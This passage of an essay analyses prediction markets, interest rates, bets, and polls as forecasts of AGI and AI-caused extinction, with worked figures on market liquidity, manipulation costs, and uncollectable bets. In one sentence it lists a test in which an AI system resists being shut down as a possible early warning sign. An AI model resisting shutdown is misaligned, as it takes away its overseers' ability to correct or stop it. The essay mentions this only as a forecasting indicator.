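Kalshi's market had even less money in it. In spring 2026, its contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 had only about $1,500 in open interest, the value of unsettled contracts that people hold. Limits on stakes can't explain this. In a November 2024 letter, Kalshi told its regulator that it was replacing position limits on a list of contracts with "accountability levels", thresholds at which an exchange can question a trader instead of refusing the trade. The letter's example was a limit of $25,000 per member, more than sixteen times the open interest in the AGI contract.

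Struct also shows individual trades on Polymarket over about three days in May 2026. Of the 50 entries, 46 were for less than $60. Traders could typically sell YES for 11 or 12 cents and buy it for a cent more, and takers paid a fee of about 0.4 cents per contract. A one-cent spread is about 8% of a 12-cent price. Three accounts that bought YES as takers and sold it within about a day lost 12% to 15% of their money.

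The same trades show how little money it takes to keep a price from being corrected. One account bought 1,028 NO contracts at 88 cents, paying $909 including the fee. Another account took the other side of the whole purchase, buying 1,028 YES contracts at 12 cents for about $124, and YES was still trading at 12 cents afterward. If the event had a 5% chance, the NO buyer's expected profit was about $68, even though the purchase hadn't moved the price.

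### Prices that contradict each other

On March 28, 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), a listing of Kalshi's odds, showed a lower probability of an announcement before July 2028 than before April 2028. Those odds are inconsistent, because any announcement before April 2028 is also before July 2028.

| Any company announces AGI before | Listed probability | Implied chance of a first announcement since the previous deadline |
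|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2028 | 51% | |
| July 1, 2028 | 48% | −3 points |
| January 1, 2029 | 56% | +8 points |
| January 1, 2030 | 57% | +1 point |
| January 1, 2031 | 62% | +5 points |

The pattern would be odd even without the impossible negative figure, because it implies that a first announcement is eight times as likely in the second half of 2028 as in all of 2029.

If traders could buy at the listed prices, they could get YES for July at 48 cents and NO for April at 49 cents. The pair would cost 97 cents and pay at least $1, or $2 if the first announcement came between the two dates. But those prices may not have been available. The prediction market guide DeFi Rate explains that a last trade shows what someone paid earlier, while an ask shows what a seller wants now. An April trade from last week at 51 cents and a July trade from this morning at 48 cents could produce the contradiction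 even if nobody could profit from it. And if each contract had a spread of only 3 or 4 cents, the pair could easily have cost more than $1. The listing is therefore good evidence that few people were trading, but weaker evidence that anyone passed up a riskless profit.

The gap between the two exchanges was larger. In June 2026, similar contracts on an announcement by OpenAI were listed at about 5 cents on Kalshi and 13 cents on Polymarket. At those prices, buying YES on Kalshi and NO on Polymarket would cost 92 cents (5 + 87). If exactly one of them pays, the trader makes 8 cents, a return of 8.7% before fees.

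The Polymarket half of this trade was available, or nearly so. People were buying NO at 88 cents in May, in amounts of up to $1,860, and ClearMarket still showed YES at 12% in early June. The Kalshi half is more doubtful, because a displayed price of 5 cents doesn't mean anyone was offering to sell at that price. The table shows how much the trade's profit depends on this, using Kalshi's 2025 formula for taker fees.

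| | At listed prices, no fees | NO at 88¢, with fees | Same, but YES on Kalshi really costs 9¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES on Kalshi | 5.0¢ | 5.3¢ | 9.6¢ |
| NO on Polymarket | 87.0¢ | 88.4¢ | 88.4¢ |
| Total | 92.0¢ | 93.8¢ | 98.0¢ |
| Return if exactly one pays | 8.7% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

A 2.0% return over about six and a half months is less than 4% a year, about what a savings account pays. An ask of 9 cents on Kalshi would therefore remove the reason for the trade, even if the displayed price were still 5 cents.

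The profit is small even in the middle column. Someone who paired the largest NO purchase in the May records (2,107 contracts) with as many YES contracts at 5 cents would invest $1,975 and make about $132. It would also be difficult to find that many YES contracts at 5 cents if the Kalshi contract was as thinly traded as its neighbor.

The trader could also lose money because the two markets are worded differently. Suppose an OpenAI executive says in an interview that the company has built AGI, and newspapers widely report it, but OpenAI publishes nothing. Polymarket could settle as YES based on the reporting, and Kalshi as NO because OpenAI hasn't verified it. Both halves of the trade would then pay nothing, and the trader would lose the entire stake.

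This risk may also explain part of the price gap. The pair's expected payout is $1 plus the chance that Kalshi's contract settles as YES, minus the chance that Polymarket's does. If Polymarket's looser wording made YES 7 percentage points more likely there, the pair would be worth 93 cents and both prices would be right. A 7-point difference seems too large for the wording alone to explain, but nobody can calculate the correct figure.

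DeFi Rate describes the same danger in two contracts that look almost identical, both on which AI will lead a public ranking on December 31, 2026. Kalshi checks the ranking of individual models at 10 a.m., while Polymarket checks the leading company at noon, and their rules for ties differ. A trader who buys opposite sides could therefore lose both bets.

Gaps of this size also occur on questions with much clearer outcomes. Dune, a site for blockchain data, compared prices on whether OpenAI would list its shares by September 30. On June 2, 2026, Kalshi's price implied 59% and Polymarket's 39%. Later that month, the figures were 24% and 15%. For a listing by the end of the year, the gap narrowed from 15 points to 11. The two exchanges don't always disagree about AGI. Drew found that prices on both implied a chance of between 11% and 15% that OpenAI would announce it in the following year.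 The 8-point gap in June therefore suggests that traders only weakly correct price differences between exchanges in general, and can't by itself show that enthusiasts had taken over one of them.

### What it costs to push a price and push it back

On Kalshi and Polymarket, a trade needs another person on the other side. Some markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. Robin Hanson designed the best-known rule for such a program, the logarithmic market scoring rule. With this rule, one can calculate exactly what it costs to distort a price and to correct it.

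Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of YES and NO contracts that the program has sold, and let *b* be a number that the market's sponsor chooses. The program keeps track of

*C* = *b* ln(*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

A trader who buys contracts pays however much the purchase increases *C*. The price of YES at any moment is *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)), so it rises as people buy YES and falls as they buy NO. A larger *b* means that each purchase moves the price less. From these formulas it follows that raising the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ by buying YES costs

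*b* ln[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)],

and lowering it from *p*₁ back to *p*₀ by buying NO costs

*b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀).

Suppose *b* is 100, the price is 5 cents, and 5% is the true probability. An enthusiast who wants the price at 20 cents pays 100 × ln(0.95/0.80), or $17, and receives 156 YES contracts. To return the price to 5 cents, an informed trader has to buy 156 NO contracts for 100 × ln 4, or $139. Those contracts are worth $148 on average, so the informed trader gains about $9 on average and the enthusiast loses the same amount.

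The correction therefore takes eight times as much money as the distortion. The Polymarket trade had the same imbalance, with $124 of YES matched against $909 of NO. If the enthusiast returns the next day with another $17, the informed trader needs another $139 while the first $139 is still tied up.

The return on correcting also falls as the price gets closer to the truth.

| Price of YES moves | Informed trader pays | Expected profit | Expected return |
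|---|---|---|---|
| From 20¢ to 15¢ | $28.77 | $4.32 | 15.0% |
| From 15¢ to 10¢ | $40.55 | $3.40 | 8.4% |
| From 10¢ to 5¢ | $69.31 | $1.67 | 2.4% |

The last step requires half the money but yields less than a fifth of the profit. A trader who could earn 5% elsewhere during a one-year wait would skip most of that step and stop at 9.5 cents.

### Who pays for liquidity

A market maker that always quotes a price will lose money to better-informed traders, and a sponsor has to cover the loss. Under Hanson's rule, if the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, which is $69 when *b* is 100. This money subsidizes traders who move the price toward the actual outcome.

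If informed traders move the price from 50 cents to 5 cents, and 5% is the right probability, they expect to make a total of $49 at the sponsor's expense. In the example with the enthusiast, the price ended where it began, so the two trades cost the sponsor nothing. The enthusiast paid for the correction, which is consistent with Hanson and Oprea's argument about noise traders.

A larger subsidy increases every amount in proportion. With *b* at 10,000, the enthusiast has to spend $1,719 to move the price to 20 cents, which will deter people betting for fun. The informed trader can expect $939 for restoring the price, a better reward for a few days of research. If the research costs $10,000, as in the earlier example, correcting this error would cover that cost only if *b* exceeded 106,000, and the sponsor would have to risk about $74,000. That is nearly the total amount people had traded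 in Polymarket's contract by June.

However, the subsidy doesn't change the ratios. Restoring the price still takes eight times as much money as distorting it, and the return is still 6.8% for the whole correction and 2.4% for the last step. A subsidy can therefore attract people who would otherwise ignore a small market, but it doesn't help those who have too little capital or better uses for it. A very large *b* can even do harm if few people trade. With *b* at 106,000, an informed trader with $139 can lower a 20-cent price by less than three hundredths of a cent, so the price stays near the sponsor's opening price.

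Since Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with each other, they subsidize liquidity by rewarding people who post offers. A 2024 Kalshi filing describes one such program, with incentives for market makers who meet set liquidity conditions. Kalshi's *Notice of Affiliate Entity Member* (2021) disclosed that a sister company, Kalshi Trading, had also been providing liquidity on the exchange on most days since June 2021. Kalshi Trading is a profit-making business that trades mainly on the spread, buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one.

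A market maker who earns money from the spread between buying and selling prices doesn't need a view about AGI. Its offers make it cheaper to bet either for or against an overpriced contract. Rewards for posting offers would therefore narrow the spread on AGI contracts, but might not move the midpoint closer to the truth.

The contracts' own fees cannot fund such rewards either. Polymarket had collected $71 in fees from its OpenAI contract by June 2026. Unless an exchange draws on its income from sports and elections, the money has to come from someone who values the forecast more than the trading, such as a foundation, a government or an AI company. An AI company would have a conflict of interest if it sponsored a contract on its own announcements.

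### How long a false price lasts

Researchers have made trades in random directions to test directly whether markets correct mispricing. These trades carry no information, so a well-functioning market should cancel their effect on the price.

Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tried to manipulate prices in the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election. Their trades moved prices at first, but other traders soon brought them back close to their previous levels. Rhode and Strumpf also studied suspected attempts to manipulate election betting, going back to New York's betting markets of the late nineteenth century, and found little evidence that anyone had distorted prices for long.

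In the Manifold experiment mentioned earlier, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and recorded prices every hour (*How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, 2025). The effects on prices faded somewhat over time but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to distort in busier markets and where people could look up an outside estimate of the probability.

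These findings are compatible because the markets were so different. A presidential election attracts constant attention, and anyone who doubts the price can check new polls. Many Manifold markets are about questions that few people follow. A trader who sees the price of an obscure question jump from 30% to 40% can't easily tell whether the purchase was random or informed, and may reasonably assume that the buyer knew something. If the purchase was random, that assumption carries the error into other traders' beliefs.

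Contracts on AGI have some of the weaknesses that made Manifold's prices easy to distort. Few people trade them, and outside estimates are of limited use. The Metaculus forecasts depend on technical tests, so someone who wants to know whether OpenAI will make an announcement by December can't simply copy them. But errors may not last as long on Polymarket as on Manifold, because Polymarket's traders can earn real money by correcting them, rather than points and reputation. In the May trades, YES went from 15 cents to 12 within about two days, though nobody can tell from the prices alone whether the change made the price more or less accurate.

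The experiments may also understate the effect of enthusiasm on prices. Rasooly and Rozzi moved each price once and then left it alone, so any correction lasted unless something else changed. People who are excited about AGI can keep buying, and each new model release gives them another reason to. Informed traders would then have to commit new money each time to correct the price, for a few dollars of expected profit.

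## Bets on catastrophe that could never be collected

In a market on human extinction, a YES contract is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, however likely extinction is. It pays nothing if humanity survives, and if humanity dies out, nobody is left to pay the holders or spend the winnings. More traders, more money and a shorter wait would all help an ordinary AGI market, but they can't fix this problem.

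### Why extinction markets don't fall to zero

A NO contract on human extinction pays $1 in every future in which its holder is alive to spend it. If waiting cost nothing, traders would buy NO at any price below $1, and the price of YES would fall to zero whether the risk of extinction was one in a million or 90%.

Manifold has markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by various years, including 2030 and 2100, and their prices have stayed well above zero. Traders leave them there because of opportunity cost. The earlier formula for the highest uncorrected YES price was 1 − (1 − *p*)/*G*, where *G* is what a dollar invested elsewhere would grow to. For extinction, *p* drops out because the trader cares only about futures in which extinction hasn't happened, so the limit becomes 1 − 1/*G*.

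| Extinction before the start of | Years from the end of 2026 | Highest uncorrected price if traders could earn 4% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 11¢ |
| 2040 | 13 | 40¢ |
| 2050 | 23 | 59¢ |
| 2100 | 73 | 94¢ |

If YES on extinction before 2100 costs 10 cents, a trader who buys NO for 90 cents earns 11% over 73 years, or 0.14% a year. Manifold's traders can't put their play money in a bank at 4% a year, but good ones can grow it much faster than that on other questions, so they have even less reason to buy NO.

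This leaves people who buy YES for other reasons to set the price. Some want to state an opinion or draw attention to the risk. Others hope to resell at a higher price after frightening news, but that profit depends entirely on what other people come to think, because the last holder gets nothing. Extinction markets therefore behave like opinion polls that give more weight to people with more play money or stronger feelings. A rise from 8 to 12 cents is decent evidence that opinion has shifted, but no trader profits from making the price match the risk.

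Scoring has the same flaw, because a forecasting site can score an extinction forecast only if people survive. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who said 20% would then get ln 0.8, or −0.22, while one who said 1% would get −0.01. A forecaster who cares about the score should therefore answer as close to 0% as the site allows. The 1% that Metaculus forecasters gave for extinction within five years of AGI may be their sincere view, but the scoring would have favored a low number whatever they believed.

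### How the risk of extinction lowers AGI prices

Contracts on when AGI will arrive have a milder version of this problem. A trader can collect on them, but only in some futures.

Call a future "paid" if the contract settles and the trader lives to spend the money. Buying YES at price *q* gains 1 − *q* if AGI arrives in a paid future, and loses *q* in a paid future without AGI. In all other futures, the trader would have no use for the money either way. The expected profit is therefore

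P(AGI and paid)(1 − *q*) − P(no AGI and paid)*q*,

which equals P(AGI and paid) − *q*P(paid). The trader breaks even when

*q* = P(AGI and paid) / P(paid).

Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and a 20% chance of killing everyone at once if it does. There is then a 40% chance that AGI arrives and people survive, a 10% chance that it arrives and everyone dies, and a 50% chance that it doesn't arrive. Traders can collect only in the 90% of cases where they survive, so a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives is priced at 40/90 of a dollar, or about 44 cents, although the probability of AGI is 50%.

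Informed traders cause this error, and the more money they bet, the worse the price becomes as an estimate of the probability. If YES costs 50 cents, a trader who correctly puts the chance of AGI at 50% expects to profit by selling, and will keep selling until the price reaches 44 cents.

If *k* is the chance that AGI kills everyone before traders can spend their winnings, the odds implied by the price are the true odds multiplied by 1 − *k*.

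| True chance of AGI by the deadline | Price if *k* is 5% | Price if *k* is 20% | Price if *k* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5¢ | 8.2¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 50% | 48.7¢ | 44.4¢ | 33.3¢ |
| 90% | 89.5¢ | 87.8¢ | 81.8¢ |

A reader could undo the distortion by dividing the odds by 1 − *k*, but people disagree widely about *k*. A price of 44.4 cents implies a 50% chance of AGI if *k* is 20%, and a 45% chance if *k* is 1%.

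The rule also assumes that in the fatal cases, traders die before they can collect and spend their winnings. If half of those cases left them enough time, the price in the example would be 47 cents (45/95). The effect should be very small for the contracts on company announcements that Kalshi and Polymarket sell, because winners would probably be paid within days of the press release.

Money may also be worth less after AGI, even to people who survive. Goods could become so cheap, or everyone so rich, that an extra dollar hardly matters. If a dollar is worth half as much in a future with AGI, the odds halve, and the price in the example falls from 44 to 29 cents. But some traders, such as those who expect to lose their jobs to AI, might value a dollar more in that future. If they valued it at 1.25 times its normal value, the price would return to 50 cents.

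For most traders, though, both effects probably lower the price, while enthusiasm raises it. If enthusiasts happen to push a 44-cent contract up to its correct price of 50 cents, someone who then marks it down to correct for hype would make it wrong.

The same formula slightly raises prices for events that make extinction *less* likely. Suppose a treaty to halt AI development has a 30% chance of being signed, and the chance of extinction before settlement is 2% with the treaty and 10% without it. Traders would pay 31.8 cents for YES, because they are more likely to survive to collect if the treaty is signed.

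### Reading AI forecasts from interest rates

Since markets on AGI are small and nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, some economists look for expectations about AI in a much larger market. In their January 2023 post *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information. They defined transformative AI as technology that either speeds up economic growth to about 30% a year or causes human extinction.

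Their argument depends on why people save. A person who expects to be very rich in ten years has little reason to save now, and so does a person who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remain. Economists summarize this in the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might die, *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer to keep their spending even over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

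Extinction risk affects interest rates through *ρ*. In an example from the post, a borrower thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year. At an interest rate of zero, this person expects a $10 loan to cost $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will have to repay it. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

Chow and colleagues then calculated how much various AI forecasts should raise the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed a 15% chance that transformative AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would bring 30% growth.

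| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that the model predicted with no transformative AI. They concluded that investors considered transformative AI within ten years very unlikely. If investors were wrong, their error was worth at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

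Even if this inference is sound, it reveals almost nothing about danger. Raising the assumed chance of extinction given transformative AI from 0 to 100% increased the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Investors would therefore produce nearly the same rate whether they expected paradise or extinction.

The argument became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which adds evidence that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. The evidence includes forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. The latest version, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (June 2026), also allows for the possibility that uncertainty about AI lowers rates by making people save more as a precaution.

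Rates have risen since the original post, but by much less than short timelines would imply. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. He thought the likely causes were monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

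### What bond prices do when AI news arrives

If the theory is right, news that AI is advancing faster than expected should raise real interest rates, but so far such news seems to have lowered them.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; last revised July 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated in the 17 releases around which the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier. They were not statistically significant for the other 13, around which the date moved later.

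In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates of the natural real interest rate, the rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, over the three-day windows around AI releases. All four fell, by totals of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, although many estimates of this rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020.

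Taken literally, the theory would mean that each release made investors expect less growth or less danger. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Investors would then have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that they barely expected transformative AI.

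They also used the logic of uncollectable bets to test whether changing fears of extinction could explain the declines. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same date are both worthless if everyone is dead. The ratio of their prices therefore depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still matters, just as the price of an AGI contract does. This ratio changed around releases for long-maturity bonds, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation. The statistical evidence is modest, as the results are marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more.

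Other models can explain why good news about AI might lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of one by Caleb Maresca, who also ran the simulated markets described earlier. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mostly to people who own stocks, while the people whose savings determine bond prices expect lower wages and save more. Faster growth might also lower rates by making US government debt safer, though Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of insurance against a US default.

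Thirty releases are a small sample, and plenty of other news moved bonds during those three years. But together the two studies make it risky to treat low interest rates as evidence that AGI is far away. Low rates are better evidence against one scenario, in which growth soon reaches 30% and almost everyone shares in it. AI could pass the Metaculus tests in 2030 without producing anything like that. Halperin, interviewed by Benzell and Fradkin in *Basil Halperin*, likewise described the argument as a "sanity check" on the shortest timelines and based his own forecast mostly on other evidence.

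### Can anyone profit by correcting the interest rate?

Critics also reply that interest rates could be wrong for decades without anyone having a reason to correct them. An investor who expects transformative AI in 2035 can bet that rates will rise, for example by selling borrowed government bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. By the rule of thumb that Chow and colleagues use, a fund of long-term bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points, so the bet could be very profitable. But it pays off only when other people change their minds. If they do so in 2030, the investor has five years to spend the profit, but if they do so only a week before AI transforms the world, the profit will be of little use, because the investor will soon be either dead or so rich that it hardly matters.

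An investor who expects others to catch on late therefore has little reason to bet. That keeps the rate low and makes it less likely that others will catch on early. A commenter on the post added that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that could last several years, and that anyone there who wanted to make one would have to leave and find someone to put up hundreds of millions of dollars.

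The post anticipated part of this reply, conceding that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before the market reacts. But it pointed out that borrowing still makes sense, because someone who borrows at today's rates and spends the money gains immediately, whether or not rates ever rise. This is a good reason for an individual to borrow, but it does little to make interest rates a reliable forecast. People can borrow only as much as lenders trust them to repay, and the spending of a few well-informed households is tiny compared with global savings. Rates would rise noticeably only if a large share of savers changed their plans.

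Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that asset prices are roughly an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. If people with a tenth of all wealth gave transformative AI a 50% chance within five years and everyone else ignored it, the 30-year rate would be only about 1.3 points higher, a tenth of the 13-point rise if everyone held that belief. The rate rose by about that much between the end of 2022 and March 2026, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. A well-informed minority could therefore hold a lot of wealth without having a recognizable effect on interest rates.

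### Bets paid in advance

Two people who disagree about extinction can still bet if the pessimist gets the money first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

The terms amount to a loan at a real interest rate of 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky and Caplan could both earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, $100 would grow to $129 over the 13 years. Yudkowsky comes out ahead if the chance of doom is above 35%, because the expected repayment is then less than $129, and Caplan comes out ahead if the chance is lower. Changing the repayment to $150 would lower the break-even chance to 14%, so offering someone loans on different terms could show fairly precisely how likely they think doom is.

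The main weakness of prepaid bets is the risk of default. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would fail to pay in a world that survived, the bet would be worth making only if Caplan put the chance of doom below 28%. A lender who demands a higher repayment may be worried about AI or about the borrower, and the terms don't show which. The usual remedy is collateral, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the world ends. Prepaid bets therefore work best for small sums between people who trust each other.

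These bets also don't appeal to every pessimist. The $100 is useful only to someone who will spend it before the catastrophe, and a pessimist with ample savings can spend those instead. Pessimists can also make much the same bet by taking out an ordinary bank loan, often at a lower rate. But the bank sets its rate without considering AI, so the loan adds nothing to a forecast.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

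Another approach settles the question with people's forecasts instead of the event. Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed "reciprocal scoring" in 2021. Each forecaster predicts what a group of other capable forecasters will answer, and earns more the closer the prediction is. If everyone expects the others to work hard at finding the truth, each forecaster can best predict their answers by doing the same.

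The XPT used this method for questions that would take too long to settle. It asked participants for their own probabilities and for predictions of what the experts and superforecasters would say, and it rewarded accurate predictions of those answers. This gives people a reason to take a question about 2100 seriously today, because they can collect the reward without waiting for the outcome or surviving a catastrophe.

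Under reciprocal scoring, a participant's reward depends on the reference group's forecast. The XPT's AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. A participant would therefore have earned the most by predicting 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, whatever the actual risk. Someone with a good but unfamiliar argument for 10% has no reason to use it unless the reference group will hear it too. Reciprocal scoring can reduce carelessness, but it rewards people for reproducing any bias the group shares.

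Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen turned a similar idea into a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Participants take turns updating a public probability, and after each turn the market may close at random. When it closes, it uses the last forecast in place of the true outcome and pays almost everyone according to how much they moved the probability toward that forecast. It pays the last few participants differently, since they can't be judged by a later forecast.

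The last participant should know more than anyone before them, because they have seen every earlier forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proved that honest reporting is each participant's best choice if they expect everyone else to report honestly. The proof assumes that participants start from the same beliefs and interpret new evidence correctly.

The payment formula shows what happens if they don't. A participant who moves the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives, if the last forecast is *f*,

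*b*[*f* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))],

where *b* sets the size of the stakes, as in Hanson's rule. Let *b* be $100, and suppose the market is at 15% when an informed participant arrives who knows that 5% is right. Moving it to 5% earns $5.07 if later participants are persuaded and the market closes there. If they move it back to 15%, the informed participant loses $7.03. The correction is profitable only if the expected last forecast is below 9.2%.

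In an ordinary market, an informed trader who holds a contract until it settles can ignore what the crowd thinks, but in a self-resolving market the crowd decides who was right. Such a market may work well when each participant knows a different piece of the answer, but it does not protect against a crowd that is too excited or too complacent about AI.

### Smaller disasters and early signs

The remaining option is to bet on related events that would leave people alive to collect. These bets are settled by what happens, so an informed minority can be proved right, but it is hard to infer the probability of extinction from their prices.

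Suppose a market's price implies a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster killing at least a million people by 2050. Extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster half as likely, the implied chance of extinction is about 0.7%. If each increase makes it a fifth as likely, the chance is about 0.02%. The market price doesn't show which ratio is right, and AI may not follow a smooth pattern, because a system capable of killing a million people might be stopped there or might be able to kill everyone.

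People may also overpay for YES on smaller disasters. Survivors of a disaster could badly need money, so a contract that pays out then works like insurance and is worth more than its probability suggests. Chow and colleagues noted a similar reversal in interest rates. The risk of a survivable disaster is thought to lower rates because people save for it, while the risk of extinction should raise them. Adding up prices for disasters of different sizes would therefore combine overpriced contracts with underpriced ones.

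Bets on early indicators settle sooner than bets on catastrophe itself. Such indicators could include a particular capability, a serious accident, or a test in which an AI system resists being shut down. Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that the best real-money question he knew of about AGI itself was Kalshi's market on whether AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

An indicator is useful only if it is much more likely in worlds heading for catastrophe than in other worlds. Suppose forecasters agree that a certain kind of accident has a 60% chance of happening by 2028 if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2050, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should raise that estimate to 14% if the accident happens by 2028, and lower it to 2.6% if the accident doesn't.

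Before 2028, however, the indicator's price is a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe. If *c* is that chance, the accident's probability is 0.6*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*), or 0.2 + 0.4*c*. A price of 22 cents therefore implies that *c* is 5%, while 20 cents implies zero and 24 cents implies 10%. Errors of 2 cents are common even in busy markets.

The 60% and 20% are also judgments that no market can settle, and people who disagree about AI risk are likely to disagree about them too. Indicator markets are more useful for building a record of who understands AI. A trader who keeps correctly predicting accidents and new capabilities deserves some trust on the larger question, though that record can't show whether the trader is right about the link between accidents and extinction.

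## Polls and panels, where nobody can bet against the crowd

Forecasting sites and expert panels avoid most of the problems described so far. Nobody has to tie up money for years, find a trader to take the other side, or survive a catastrophe to collect. But these methods also lack arbitrage, the market's way of correcting errors. A forecaster who thinks the median is wrong can enter only one answer, which is counted once, while a trader can keep betting against a price they think is wrong.

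The blog post *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether would not collapse in 2021. The critic could have offered to bet a large sum at 10% on an exchange, but on Metaculus their answer counted for no more than a stranger's guess. The Good Judgment Project, which ran forecasting tournaments, once let people indicate how confident they were in a forecast. According to Metaculus, this didn't work and the project abandoned it.

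### How a median, a mean and a price respond to the same people

Suppose informed forecasters' dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2070, so their median is 2050. Enthusiasts then join until they make up 20% of the group, and they all give dates before 2030. Half of all answers fall before the new median. Enthusiasts give 20% of all answers, so the other 30% must come from informed forecasters. Since informed forecasters are 80% of the group, the new median is at their 37.5th percentile (30/80), which is 2045, no matter how far before 2030 the enthusiasts' dates are.

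If enthusiasts make up a share *c* of the total, the median falls (0.5 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of the way through the informed group's answers. When *c* is 40%, that is the 16.7th percentile, or late 2036. The median stays within the range of the informed group's answers until enthusiasts reach half of the total, at which point they control the result.

A few extreme forecasts can move a mean by any amount. If 4% of forecasters give a number 100 times too high and the rest are right, the mean is about five times too high. Extreme answers mostly make a mean date too late, because nobody can sensibly give a date in the past but some people answer "never". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and recorded "never" as 100 million years. Its main timeline question had 1,714 respondents, so a single "never" would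 delay the mean date by more than 58,000 years.

They avoided this by averaging probabilities instead of dates. For each year, they averaged the respondents' probabilities that the milestone would be reached by then, and they reported the year in which this average passed 50%. Any one of the 1,714 respondents could therefore change a year's average by at most 0.06 percentage points.

We can compare both kinds of average with a market price on a yes-or-no question. Suppose the informed participants all put the probability at 5%, the uninformed all put it at 30%, and the informed are right. Suppose also that each informed trader in the market has ten times as much money as each uninformed one.

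| Uninformed share of participants | Median | Mean | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 5.6¢ |
| 40% | 5% | 15% | 6.6¢ |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 8.3¢ |
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 12.1¢ |

*The market prices assume log utility, so they are averages weighted by wealth.*

The median is the most accurate of the three when informed people are in the majority and the least accurate when they are not. The market's advantage in the lower rows comes entirely from the assumption that informed traders are richer. If everyone had the same amount of money, the price would equal the mean, and if the enthusiasts were richer, the price would be less accurate than the mean.

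The median's resistance to outliers also limits the influence of a well-informed minority. If 20% of a panel is informed, and they all give later dates than everyone else, the median moves only to the uninformed group's 62.5th percentile, however good the evidence for a later date is.

This makes it hard to choose between the two averages for AI risk. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. If the people who gave high numbers understood the danger better than their colleagues, the median gives their answers too little weight, but if they were careless or inclined to exaggerate, the mean gives them too much.

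A median can also hide outcomes that forecasters take seriously. *Metaculus and medians* describes a 2022 question on how many people would catch monkeypox that year. The headline median from 203 users was 248,000 infections, but their combined distribution gave a 10% chance of almost five million, and its mean was about 1.7 million. A government stocking vaccines would want to know about that risk. For the date of AGI, however, the post describes the median as more useful than the mean.

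### Who chooses to answer

The mix of participants depends on who chooses to answer, and people who find AI exciting or frightening are more likely to do so.

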